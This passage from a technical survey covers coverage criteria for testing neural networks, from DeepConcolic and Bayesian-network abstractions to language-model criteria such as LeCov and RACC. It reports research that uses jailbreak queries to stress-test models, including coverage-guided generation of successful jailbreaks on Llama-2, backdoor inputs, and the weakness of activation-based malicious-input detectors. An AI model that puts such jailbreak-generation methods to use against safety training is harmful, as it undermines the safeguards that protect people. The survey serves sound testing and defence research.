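An entry is covered if its conditional probability is at least ε. It also counts as covered if the feature's interval has a probability below ε, because feature coverage already penalises that gap. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score.

In the example, all four intervals are common, so the 100 images have a feature coverage of 100 percent. One of the four entries in B's table is zero, so dependence coverage and the combined score are both 75 percent. The missing target is an image with A high and B low.

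If the suite contains only the 54 images for which both features are low, feature coverage falls to 50 percent. In B's table, the low-low entry is covered, and the two entries for B high count as covered because B is never high. The remaining entry has no data because A is never high. If the tester counts it as uncovered, dependence coverage is still 75 percent, the same as for the full set. The combined score falls to 37.5 percent, reflecting the loss that dependence coverage does not show.

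Since ε is a share of the tests, adding tests can lower the score. With ε = 0.01, one test in 100 is enough to cover an interval. If the tester adds 900 tests that miss the interval, the interval's probability falls to 0.001 and it is no longer covered. It would stay covered under the usual definition of coverage.

Berthier and colleagues describe dependence coverage as a counterpart of MC/DC. However, it measures only whether certain intervals occur together, while sign-sign coverage requires two tests that isolate the effect of one neuron. As with IDC, some combinations may be impossible. If B copied A, no image could produce low-high or high-low, and a suite that covered both intervals of B could not exceed 50 percent dependence coverage.

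### Generating inputs for missed targets

Berthier and colleagues generate tests with DeepConcolic, a tool based on a method that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic": the tool alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving equations that describe it. For feature coverage, it repeats these steps:

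1. Find an interval whose probability in the current suite is below ε.
2. Choose an existing test whose feature value is close to that interval.
3. Write the network up to that layer as linear constraints, and add the requirement that the feature must fall in the interval.
4. Find the input that meets the constraints with the smallest possible change to any pixel.
5. Run the network on the new input and keep it if it is close enough to the original. If the label has changed, record an adversarial example.
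6. Update the probabilities.

For a missed dependency, the constraints also specify the intervals of the features in the previous layer.

Suppose the feature is h1 + h2 in the two-neuron network, and no test has reached the interval from 1.6 upward. The nearest test is (0.6, 0.6), with a sum of 1.2. The smallest change that reaches the interval adds 0.2 to each input, giving (0.8, 0.8). The network's answer correctly switches from "no" to "yes". But DeepConcolic would report an adversarial example if it considered a change of 0.2 small enough, because it assumes that nearby inputs should have the same label. Berthier, Sun and colleagues explain in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) that the tester sets this distance limit. A smaller limit makes such false alarms less likely but also puts more intervals out of reach.

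The solver's answer often misses the target interval when the real network runs it. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to information lost in reducing a layer to a few features. The constraints on ReLU look like a more direct cause. They require a neuron's output to be at least zero and at least its weighted sum, but as written they set no upper limit. The solver can therefore reach the interval with activations that the real network would never produce. Alshareef describes a stricter encoding for DeepConcolic that keeps each ReLU in the state it had for the starting input.

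### Results on handwritten digits

Berthier and colleagues tested two small networks that classify MNIST digits. The first has a convolutional layer that outputs 5,408 values, a layer of 42 neurons and an output layer of ten. It reached about 98 percent accuracy. The second adds a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. They extracted features from the last two layers, using various settings. For each of the two kinds of coverage, they report 360 runs of up to 100 iterations, starting from 10, 100 or 1,000 correctly classified images.

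In the feature-coverage runs, 10 to 60 percent of iterations produced a new test. Coverage rose in steps, often with long plateaus, and the number of new tests did not correlate with the coverage achieved. This is partly because the score does not reflect progress towards an interval until a test enters it. PCA and ICA performed about equally well.

Many runs for dependence coverage stopped early. In some, the tool had tried every available pair of target and starting image. In others, dependence coverage had reached 100 percent while some feature intervals remained uncovered. This can happen because entries for missed intervals count as covered.

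Berthier and colleagues tried holding the layer's other features constant to bring the solver's answers closer to their targets. They compared 40 runs with this restriction and 40 without it. With it, the generated inputs ended up closer to their targets overall, but their improvement over the starting images was not noticeably greater. The restriction had hardly any effect in the network with max-pooling.

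The tool found most of its adversarial examples in the first 30 to 40 iterations, and mostly when the intervals included the open-ended ones outside the training range. Berthier and colleagues conclude that looking for feature values absent from the training data is a good way to find unusual failures. That is plausible, but they did not compare the number of failures with the number that random changes of the same size would have found. Searching for the smallest change also favours adversarial examples, as it did for sign-sign coverage. The results show that the method can generate tests for hidden features, but not that test suites with higher feature coverage expose more errors.

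### Does the Bayesian network reproduce the original?

Alshareef turned the Bayesian network into a classifier by adding a node for the image's class. The classifier uses the original network to compute an image's features, finds the interval each one falls in, and looks up the most probable class. The table compares the classifier's accuracy, using features from three layers, with the original network's accuracy on 10,000 test images. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

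| Data | Features per layer | Intervals per feature | Bayesian network | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 3 | 5 | 82.91% | 97.78% |
| MNIST, smaller network | 5 | 5 | 97.67% | 97.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 5 | 71.49% | 89.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 5 | 87.98% | 89.03% |
| MNIST, larger network | 3 | 4 | 93.08% | 99.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 4 | 63.02% | 81.04% |

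With five features per layer, the Bayesian network came within about one percentage point of the original on the two simpler tasks, but the gap on CIFAR-10 was 18 points. A few features evidently retain most of the information needed to tell digits or clothes apart.

These figures measure agreement with the correct labels, not with the original network's predictions. On the smaller MNIST network, both classifiers must have been right on at least 95 percent of the images, so they largely agreed. On CIFAR-10, their predictions must have differed on at least 18 percent of the images. Alshareef fitted the class node to the correct labels of the training images, so the Bayesian network learned to classify images from the features rather than to reproduce the original network's predictions.

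Differences between the Bayesian network and the original network matter most when the original is wrong. On CIFAR-10 images altered by a version of the PGD attack, the original network's accuracy was 19.80 percent and the Bayesian network's was 39.07 percent. Alshareef considers the higher accuracy a sign of robustness, although the attack targeted only the original network. For a tester, it is a drawback because the Bayesian network failed to reproduce many of the errors that testing is supposed to find.

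The experiments in the last two rows of the table are also close to the practical limit. In them, Alshareef linked the class node to all nine features. Each feature has four intervals, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 could cover at most 19 percent of them.

### Weighting features by importance

Feature coverage treats all features equally, whether or not the network's decisions depend on them. Alshareef therefore gave each feature a weight. She moved one feature of each training image into a neighbouring interval and recalculated the probability that the Bayesian network assigned to the image. The distance between the old and new probabilities measures the feature's sensitivity, and

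weight of a feature = its distance / sum of the distances for all features

The ranking of features depends on the distance measure. In an example with six features from a small MNIST network, summing the absolute changes gives the highest weight (0.20) to the second feature of the middle layer, while a correlation-based distance gives it (0.25) to the second feature of the first layer.

Alshareef chose between the distances using a second measure of importance, the number of images whose predicted class changes when a feature moves to a neighbouring interval. On the larger MNIST network, the resulting weights for six features ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. She then selected a distance that ranked the features similarly, so agreement between the two measures is not independent evidence that the weights are right.

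Both measures alter the Bayesian network's input rather than the original network's activations, so their results can reflect how Alshareef connected the nodes. When she linked the class node only to the last layer's features, moving a feature in an earlier layer changed no predictions, although the original network computes its answer through that layer. Xie and colleagues' masking test is more direct because it changes neurons in the original network.

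Alshareef used the weights to calculate a weighted average of feature coverage and to make DeepConcolic target the most important features first. She reports that the weighted criteria reached higher coverage than the unweighted ones and that the tool still found adversarial examples. But the higher coverage may come only from the change in formula. For example, if a test suite covers all the intervals of a feature with weight 0.8 and half the intervals of a feature with weight 0.2, its coverage is 75 percent unweighted and 90 percent weighted.

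Weighting helps testers with limited time decide what to test first. But it also makes gaps in low-weight features easier to overlook, and Alshareef warns that an untested region that seems trivial may contain a fatal error.

### Inferring dependencies from data

Ji and colleagues presented the causality-aware coverage criterion (CC) in 2023 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. CC also tests relations between units, in this case neurons. They infer these relations instead of assuming that every neuron in one layer affects every neuron in the next. *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, 2025) describes modelling the network as a graph of causes and effects and measuring how well a test suite exercises the inferred relations.

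This could remove many meaningless targets. Two neurons' activations may rise together because one neuron drives the other or because both respond to the same part of the image. Dependence coverage would treat both cases alike, while a successful causal analysis would separate them. However, standard causal inference is difficult to apply to a neural network. In *DL_CC*, the criterion's code repository, Ji says that CC relies on several shortcuts based on knowledge of how these networks work.

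The repository reports that CC outperformed earlier criteria with moderate overhead. The tests used diverse real images, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs, which contain a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. The repository describes the score as how much a test suite provides new causal relations. By that description, the relations depend partly on the test data, so a tester may not have a complete list of targets in advance or know what share a suite has covered.

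## Neuron coverage applied to language models

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its output one token at a time. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The criteria described so far were designed mainly for image classifiers, and applying them to transformers raises new problems in how to define them and how much computation they need.

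### What changes in a transformer

An image classifier computes one set of activations per image, but a language model computes one per token. The tester has to reduce these to a single result, and how they do this affects the coverage score. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on one token of a 20-token question and 0 on the rest. With a threshold of 0.25, the neuron is covered if the tester checks every token. If the tester averages over the tokens, the result is 0.2 and the neuron is not covered. If the tester checks only the last token, the neuron is covered only if the active token comes last.

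It is also harder to tell whether a language model has failed a test. A class label is right or wrong, but two correct answers to a question may share hardly any words. A person or another model has to judge them, and Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) warn in *AcTracer* that model judges can be biased and inconsistent.

Single neurons are doubtful test targets in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) describes this as widespread in language models. If a neuron responds to both recipes and threats, a recipe is enough to cover it, so the coverage score will not show that the test suite contains no threats.

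*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured how much the neurons active for different kinds of text overlap in GPT-2, an early language model. The 30 percent of neurons most active for positive film reviews shared more than 60 percent of their members with the 30 percent most active for negative ones. Two random sets of that size would share about 30 percent. This is only weak evidence that the neurons respond to unrelated things, because both kinds of review are about films and some neurons may be active for almost any text.

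### Which criteria remain usable

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) ruled out most existing criteria because they require too much computation. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage need the range of each neuron's activations on the training data, and surprise adequacy needs the training activations themselves. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and outside testers usually cannot get the data.

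Zhou and colleagues used 5.2 terabytes to save the internal states for 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002 percent of the training data. At that rate, saving the states for all the training data would take 2.6 million terabytes. A tester who only wants the ranges can avoid this storage by keeping a running minimum and maximum for each neuron, but would still have to run all the training data through the model. Zhou and colleagues also excluded NPC, because its path extraction was designed for small networks, and the causality-aware criterion CC, because it takes hundreds of times as long as neuron coverage.

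That left five criteria. The first three are neuron coverage, top-k coverage and NLC, calculated without training data. The fourth, top-k patterns, counts the different combinations of the most active neurons. The fifth, TensorFuzz coverage, counts clusters of activation vectors, so a new vector adds coverage only if it lies far enough from earlier ones.

Ren and colleagues chose a different list in their 2026 study. They dropped the top-k criteria as too complex, although Zhou and colleagues had run them on a model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They also dropped sign-sign coverage, which compares every pair of tests, about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 tests. They kept CC but restricted it to three layers, and they kept the criteria that need activation ranges. Those criteria are feasible if the tester estimates the ranges from a sample, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge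 that there is no established rule for the sample size.

The size of the sample used to set each neuron's range can determine the strong activation coverage score. If the sample and the test suite are similar and equally large, a neuron's highest activation is equally likely to occur in either. About half the neurons will then exceed their range by chance, giving a score of about 50 percent. Doubling the test suite would raise it to about 67 percent. Ren and colleagues' classification results are close to this pattern. Their 5,000 ordinary inputs scored 45 to 50 percent, and adding 5,000 altered ones raised the score to between 62 and 70 percent. The criterion may therefore have largely measured the number of tests.

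### Ordinary and jailbreak queries

Zhou and colleagues tested their five criteria on OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it, whose names give their number of parameters in millions (M) or billions (B). They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 of one other kind:

- paraphrases of ordinary queries
- harmful requests, which a model with safety training normally refuses
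- jailbreak queries, which try to make a model comply with such requests

They argued that a good criterion should change little for paraphrases but rise sharply for jailbreak queries. The table shows the average increase over the original score across the four models, measured in the attention layers at the last token of the query.

| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Harmful requests added | Jailbreak queries added |
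|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

The number of top-k patterns reflected little more than the number of tests. On Llama-2, 1,500 queries produced 1,500 patterns, and 500 paraphrases added 495 more, even though Zhou and colleagues recorded only the most active neuron in each layer. NLC separated the two kinds of query most clearly on average, but its increase for jailbreak queries ranged from 5 percent on Llama-2 to 109 percent on OPT. Zhou and colleagues therefore preferred neuron coverage and top-k coverage, which were more consistent across models.

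Neuron coverage still rose by an average of 10.7 percent when jailbreak queries replaced 500 ordinary ones in a suite of 1,500, so the size of the suite does not explain the increase. However, the increase depends on the layer. In the feed-forward layers, adding jailbreak queries raised neuron coverage by only 3.0 percent.

These results are good evidence that unusual inputs produce unusual activations, but they provide little evidence on whether a test suite with higher coverage is better at finding failures. Neuron coverage rose most on Pythia, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual wording of jailbreak queries may contribute to the rise in such models. They also measured coverage before the model had written anything, so the scores describe only the queries. In the three larger models, the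 difference between jailbreak queries and paraphrases shrank as the answer went on.

Unusual but harmless queries would have been a useful control. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a related test. Adding harmless prompts to suites of harmful ones raised average neuron-level coverage by 21.56 percent on one dataset and 43.26 percent on another.

### Detection, prioritisation and test generation

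Zhou and colleagues tried three practical uses of coverage. To detect jailbreak queries, they counted the active neurons in each block's attention layer and trained a small classifier on these counts. The classifier averaged 93.61 percent accuracy over three models and six sets of queries. On Pythia, though, it flagged 18 percent of the ordinary questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a service where most queries are ordinary.

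*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers trained on internal activations to detect malicious input relied mainly on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, not on meaning. Zhou and colleagues' classifier, which uses neuron counts, may have the same weakness. Even a successful detector shows only that activations carry information about the query, not that coverage measures the quality of a test suite.

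For prioritisation, a query counted as important if it raised coverage by more than the average paraphrase did. This rule separated 500 paraphrases from 500 jailbreak queries with 84 to 91 percent accuracy, depending on the model. But the threshold came from paraphrases of the same kind, and the test contained no ordinary questions on new subjects. A realistic pool would include such questions, so a tester would need to know how the method ranks them.

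The third experiment tests more directly whether coverage helps find failures. Zhou and colleagues started with five queries for Llama-2 and generated 250 jailbreak queries over five rounds, each time continuing from the candidate that raised coverage most. By the last round there were 32 successful queries, compared with 12 when they chose candidates at random. This is a clear advantage, but it comes from one model and very few starting queries.

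### Errors compared with harmless alterations

Ren and colleagues included the control that many earlier studies lacked. They tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters, including BERT, T5 and Llama. They used four datasets for classification tasks, such as sorting news articles or judging the sentiment of reviews, and two for translation and summarisation. They averaged each neuron's activation over all input tokens.

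The classification experiment began with 5,000 inputs that the model labelled correctly, then added either 5,000 altered inputs that it got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. The table shows how many percentage points coverage rose in each case for the models that, like Llama, only generate text from left to right.

| Criterion | Harmless alterations | Alterations that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
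| Neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection (k = 100) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| CC | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues found that errors added just 0.32 percent to coverage across all criteria and types of model. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors do have a measurable effect on coverage, but a tester who saw boundary coverage rise by 22 points could not tell whether the new inputs had exposed any failures. Ren and colleagues describe CC as the share of possible links between neurons that the test suite reveals. It responded proportionally more to errors than the other criteria did, but its scores were very low, with 5,000 ordinary inputs revealing only 1.7 percent of possible links in Llama.

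### Diversity and balance

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues adapted Yuan and colleagues' test of variety to language. They compared 5,000 different texts with two repetitive suites made of altered copies of a small subset of those texts. One repetitive suite also had 5,000 texts, and the other was larger. They expected the varied suite to score highest and the smaller repetitive suite lowest. By their count, this order held in 26 of 33 classification cases. Their tables for translation and summarisation show it in 18 of 22 cases. For Llama, strong activation coverage was 45.1 percent for the varied suite and 26.5 percent for the repetitive suite of the same size.

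NLC accounts for many of the exceptions. Its basic version scored the varied suite well above both repetitive ones every time, so Ren and colleagues' conclusion that NLC is somewhat random is too harsh on that version. It sometimes reversed the order of the two repetitive suites, but whether more alterations of the same few texts count as greater variety is debatable. The version that updates only when the score would rise has a more serious defect, because its result depends on the order of the tests.

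Ren and colleagues also examined what they call sample fairness, meaning an even balance of classes. They compared 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 cases. For BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 59.0, 67.5 and 83.0 percent. Counting labels takes less work where they exist, but the researchers suggest using coverage to choose which unlabelled texts people should label.

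### Generating tests with coverage

In their last experiment, Ren and colleagues altered 1,000 starting texts at random to produce 10,000 new ones, and 1,589 of these caused errors. They then repeated the process but kept any text that raised coverage and altered it again. Neuron coverage alone gave 1,604 errors, strong activation coverage 1,801 and boundary coverage 1,815. Using all three together gave 2,045, which is 29 percent more errors than random alteration and an error rate 4.56 percentage points higher.

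The improvement may not come from coverage. Repeatedly altered texts can drift further from the original, which makes errors more likely whatever rule decides which texts to keep. The combined method also took an extra 265 seconds. Random alteration could find another 456 errors by producing about 2,870 more texts. For translation and summarisation, the combined method took over two hours longer. Ren and colleagues do not compare the methods at equal running time.

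### LeCov

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, designed nine criteria specifically for language models. (The lead author is not the Xie of NPC, although the two teams overlap.) The criteria use three kinds of unit:

- **Attention heads**, the parallel parts of an attention layer. LeCov summarises each head's output by its mean, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) or kurtosis (weight of extreme values), and divides the range of each statistic into sections.
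- **Neurons over time.** A neuron counts as covered if it exceeds a threshold at any step of the answer, if it does so at more than a set number of steps, or if it is among the most active in its layer at any step.
- **Uncertainty.** The test targets are sections of the range of the model's uncertainty about the next token, or of the probability it gives to its output.

The experiments used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, and Vicuna, a model derived from Llama. Three of the four datasets contained factual questions, and the fourth contained openings of texts that a model might continue in a toxic way. Other models judged whether the outputs were false or toxic.

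No criterion was reliably best at picking out likely failures. For Vicuna, the criterion based on output probability had a lower error than random selection on TriviaQA (0.42 to 0.45, compared with 0.50 to 0.52) but a higher error on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions (0.66 to 0.68, compared with 0.55 to 0.57).

LeCov also used coverage to guide test generation, with a better baseline than Ren and colleagues used. The baseline also kept some altered prompts to alter again, but chose them at random. For the smaller Llama-2 on Natural Questions, 86 percent of tests caused a failure when the program kept prompts that activated a new neuron at any step, compared with 60 percent for the random method. This is the most direct evidence in LeCov that coverage helps find failures. The result is puzzling, though, because 1,000 tests from a single category of TruthfulQA had already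 covered 91 percent of that model's neurons by the same criterion. With so few neurons left to activate, coverage should have done little to guide the search.

### AcTracer

AcTracer uses activations to estimate a model's benchmark score from a small labelled sample, not to calculate coverage. It takes the activations from one middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32, just before the model generates its first token. It reduces them with PCA and clusters the prompts into equal-sized groups with similar activations. It then samples more heavily from groups whose results vary more, and uses the model's confidence in its answers to choose representative prompts within each group.

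Coverage criteria usually assume that inputs with similar internal states lead to similar results, and this approach tests that assumption. If it holds, a few prompts can represent their whole group. Huang and colleagues could check the estimates against the actual score on the full benchmark, but a coverage score has no such reference value.

The evaluation of AcTracer covered five models and seven datasets on general knowledge, mathematics, exam questions, truthfulness and programming. AcTracer gave the most accurate estimates in 26 of 32 comparisons with five other sampling methods. For Llama-3 on Natural Questions, its error was 37 percent lower than the best competitor's. AcTracer uses the model's confidence as well as its activations to guide sampling, so these results are not due to the activations alone.

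One of the exceptions was truthfulness in Llama-2, where AcTracer's error was about twice that of the best method. Huang and colleagues suspect that PCA picks up different information in different models, and that finding activations related to truthfulness may require a method aimed at that property.

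## RACC: safety-related directions as test targets in language models

RACC, short for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, is a set of six criteria for testing how a language model handles harmful requests. Wei and colleagues use the kind of targeted method for safety that Huang and colleagues suggested for truthfulness. They run a small set of harmful prompts through the model, find the directions in which its activations vary most across prompts, and use those directions as test targets. The criteria ignore the rest of the activations, so a prompt about cooking should add almost nothing to the coverage score, even if it activates many new neurons.

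### Representation engineering

RACC takes its targets from representation engineering, in which researchers look for concepts in the combined activations of many neurons. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying the activations by their weights and adding the products gives a number, the projection, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction.

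Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, divide the work into reading, which finds a direction that tracks a concept, and control, which changes the activations along it to alter the model's output. To find a direction for truthfulness, they

1. show the model true and false statements and ask how truthful each one is,
2. record the activations at the last token of each prompt, and
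3. subtract the activations for one prompt in a pair from those for the other, then find the direction in which these differences vary most.

Between 5 and 128 prompts are usually enough. If the two prompts in a pair differ only in the concept, subtraction removes most of what they share. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* also describes contrasting pairs as the way to identify concepts.

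Zou and colleagues tested their truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA by choosing the answer with the best projection onto that direction instead of the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Average accuracy for three Llama 2 chat models rose from 32.3 percent to between 56.8 and 60.7 percent, depending on which prompts were used to find the direction.

A direction can predict a concept without affecting what the model does. Zou and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of evidence:

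- **Correlation:** the projection predicts the concept, ideally on new kinds of data.
- **Manipulation:** strengthening or suppressing the direction changes the model's behaviour.
- **Termination:** removing the direction impairs the behaviour, so the direction is necessary.
- **Recovery:** restoring the direction after removing it brings the behaviour back, so the direction is sufficient.

The experiments on RACC provide only the first kind.

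### Principal component analysis in two dimensions

RACC finds its directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which Berthier and colleagues also used for their hidden features. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that four prompts produce these activations:

| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection on first direction | Projection on second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
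| B | 6 | 7 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| C | 4 | 3 | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| D | 3 | 4 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

Each neuron's average is 5. PCA subtracts the averages and looks for weights w1 and w2, with w1² + w2² = 1, that give the largest variance to

projection = w1·(a1 − 5) + w2·(a2 − 5)

where a1 and a2 are the two activations. The answer here is (0.71, 0.71). The second direction, at right angles to it, is (0.71, −0.71). The projections have a variance of 4.5 on the first direction and 0.5 on the second, so the first alone retains 90 percent of the total.

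With more neurons, the directions come from the covariance matrix S, a table of every neuron's variance and every pair's covariance. Each direction w satisfies S·w = λ·w, where λ is the variance along it. In the example, both neurons have a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 2, so multiplying S by (0.71, 0.71) gives 4.5 times that vector.

If A and B ask about weapons and C and D about fraud, the first direction separates the two subjects. But PCA receives no subject labels, and it would find the same direction if these activations reflected prompt length instead. In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) point out that the sign of a direction is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both weights would be equally correct and would give C and D the positive projections.

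### From 100 prompts to 64 directions

Wei and colleagues start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from the categories of a safety benchmark. They record the model's hidden states (the vectors that one block passes to the next) at layers 15 to 18 of 32, because earlier studies found that middle layers capture meaning well. At each layer, they apply PCA and keep the 64 directions with the most variance. They then project each test prompt's hidden states onto these directions, calculate coverage for each layer, and average the four results.

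This reduces the 4,096 numbers in a Llama 2 7B hidden state to 64, so coverage takes little compute to measure. However, 100 prompts can vary in at most 99 directions, so RACC keeps about two thirds of them, including many with little variance. Jolliffe and Cadima report that when variables far outnumber observations, the directions in a sample sometimes differ greatly from those in the population. Some of the later directions may therefore depend on which 100 prompts were in the calibration set.

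The calibration set contains no harmless prompts, so standard PCA will find how harmful prompts differ from one another, not how they differ from harmless ones. A neuron with an activation of 10 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one would detect harm perfectly, but PCA would give it no weight because its activation doesn't vary within the calibration set. Differences among harmful prompts are useful for checking that a test suite covers different kinds of harm, such as fraud and weapons. But the method does not guarantee that harmless prompts will have small projections.

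### The six criteria

Three of the criteria look at directions one at a time, and three look at combinations. The table gives the default settings.

| Criterion | Test targets in each layer | A prompt exercises a target if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | 64 directions | its projection on the direction exceeds 5 |
| Top-k feature coverage | 64 directions | the direction is one of its two strongest |
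| Feature intensity coverage | 10 sections of each direction's range | its projection falls in that section |
| Semantic cluster coverage | 32 clusters of calibration prompts | that cluster's centre is the nearest |
| Pairwise concept coverage | 2,016 pairs of directions | its projections on both directions exceed 2.5 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | 32 clusters | that cluster's centre is the nearest but more than 8 away |

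The first three adapt neuron coverage, top-k coverage and k-multisection coverage, with directions in place of neurons. If f_j(x) is the projection of prompt x on direction j, then

safety feature coverage = (directions j with f_j(x) > 5 for at least one prompt x) / 64

pairwise concept coverage = (pairs i, j with f_i(x) > 2.5 and f_j(x) > 2.5 for the same prompt x) / 2,016

The 2,016 pairs are 64 × 63 / 2. For a small count, take three directions and three prompts:

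| Prompt | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 4 |

P exercises direction 1 and Q exercises direction 2, but no prompt exceeds 5 on direction 3, so safety feature coverage is 2/3. Top-1 feature coverage is 3/3 because each direction is the strongest for one prompt. P exercises the pair (1, 2) and R exercises the pair (1, 3), so pairwise coverage is 2/3. A fourth prompt with the projections (0, 3, 3) would cover the remaining pair, (2, 3), without changing the other two scores.

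If the prompts fall into three of four clusters, semantic cluster coverage is 75 percent. If only one prompt lies at a distance of more than 8 from its nearest centre, cluster boundary coverage for the same four clusters is 25 percent.

### Paraphrases, harmless prompts and successful attacks

Wei and colleagues set three design principles for a safety criterion. Its score should not rise for paraphrases of prompts already in the suite, should not rise for harmless prompts, and should rise for jailbreak prompts that elicit harmful output. They tested these principles on Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The harmful prompts came from SorryBench, which has more than 400 in 44 categories, and OR-Bench-Toxic, which has thousands in ten categories. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

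Each experiment started with a suite of direct harmful requests and either added prompts or replaced some of the originals. The table shows the change relative to the original suite, averaged over the three models. The RACC score averages the changes in all six criteria, and the neuron-level score averages the changes in the five older criteria that Zhou and colleagues kept.

| Change to the suite | SorryBench, RACC | SorryBench, neuron-level | OR-Bench, RACC | OR-Bench, neuron-level |
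|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts added | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases added | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts added | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks added | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |
| Some replaced by paraphrases | −7.00% | −0.60% | −8.34% | 6.73% |
| Some replaced by harmless prompts | −4.90% | 16.76% | −9.57% | 30.35% |
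| Some replaced by successful jailbreaks | 3.32% | 1.58% | 11.28% | 0.70% |

On these averages, RACC ranks the suites in the intended order. It differs most clearly from the neuron-level score on harmless prompts, which raised the neuron-level score more than any other addition but hardly affected RACC. RACC partly fails on paraphrases, which on OR-Bench raised it by more than half as much as new harmful prompts did.

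The average neuron-level increase of 21.56 percent exaggerates the contrast. Plain neuron coverage was already about 99 percent on SorryBench and rose by only 0.56 percent with harmless prompts added. Most of the average increase came from top-k coverage, top-k patterns and TensorFuzz coverage. Top-k coverage started at about 1 percent, so its 28 percent relative increase is less than half a percentage point.

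A small increase also does not prove that harmless prompts leave the directions inactive. Harmless prompts may activate many targets that the harmful prompts had already covered, which would not raise the score. Scoring harmless prompts alone would show whether they do, but Wei and colleagues do not report that score.

### Results that break the expected order

There are many exceptions to the averages. When Wei and colleagues added ordinary harmful prompts to the SorryBench suite, safety feature coverage on Vicuna rose by 9.51 percent. Adding successful jailbreaks raised it by only 4.59 percent, although the third principle requires jailbreaks to produce the larger increase. On OR-Bench, paraphrases raised coverage on Vicuna by 7.07 percent, compared with 2.25 percent for new harmful prompts. Replacing some of the prompts with jailbreaks lowered coverage by 4.04 percent.

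On Qwen, scores on two criteria had almost no room to rise because the original suites already reached 99 to 100 percent for safety feature coverage and 100 percent for pairwise coverage. The thresholds of 5 and 2.5 are evidently too low for the size of Qwen's projections, so a tester would have to set them separately for each model.

Vicuna's combined RACC score on SorryBench rose by 7.63 percent with jailbreaks and 7.62 percent with ordinary harmful prompts. In two later experiments that appear to include the same default settings, the increases were 10.20 and 5.76 percent in one and 7.94 and 7.65 percent in the other. The advantage for jailbreaks ranges from 0.01 to 4.44 points. Wei and colleagues draw the suites at random, which may explain the variation. Because the advantage varies this much, a single comparison is weak evidence of whether jailbreaks raise RACC more than ordinary harmful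 prompts do.

### Layers, calibration sets and thresholds

The difference between jailbreaks and ordinary harmful prompts also depends on the layer. At layers 15 and 16, Vicuna's combined score rose by nearly the same amount for both. At layer 17 it rose by 13.83 percent for jailbreaks and 7.82 percent for ordinary harmful prompts, and at layer 18 by 9.55 and 8.73 percent. Layer 17 therefore accounts for most of the difference, although Wei and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer is not critical. At layer 17, paraphrases also raised the score by 10.46 percent, more than new harmful prompts did.

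Ten calibration prompts were too few. They allow at most nine directions, and with them jailbreaks raised Vicuna's combined score by 0.73 percent, compared with 1.71 percent for ordinary harmful prompts. With 20, 50 and 100 calibration prompts, jailbreaks raised the score more than ordinary harmful prompts did. The same was true when Wei and colleagues varied the number of directions from 16 to 128, though 100 prompts cannot produce 128 directions with nonzero variance.

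The threshold experiments contradict Wei and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks consistently raised coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts did, whatever the settings. Their tables for Vicuna give three fixed settings for each of the six criteria on both benchmarks, or 36 comparisons. Jailbreaks raised coverage more in four of these and less in 29, with three ties.

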